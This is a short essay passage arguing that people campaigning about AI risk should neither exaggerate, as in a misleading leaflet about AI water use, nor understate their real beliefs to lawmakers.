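A campaign that gives up an effective exaggeration may lose a vote it could have won, and its opponents may accept no such limit. Super PACs that want weaker AI laws ran advertisements that barely mentioned AI. But the belief that human survival is at stake is a poor excuse for a misleading leaflet about water, because people with bad causes also believe that theirs are vital and can use the same excuse. Advocates also lose more than most campaigners when someone catches them exaggerating, because they are asking the public to take their word about a disaster that nobody has seen. They may also be mistaken about the danger, and others can only correct them if they have said what they really think.

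The rule is also a reason to avoid understatement. If an advocate thinks AI will probably kill everyone, but tells a senator only that companies should publish annual safety reports, the senator may pass a law requiring the reports and consider the problem solved.
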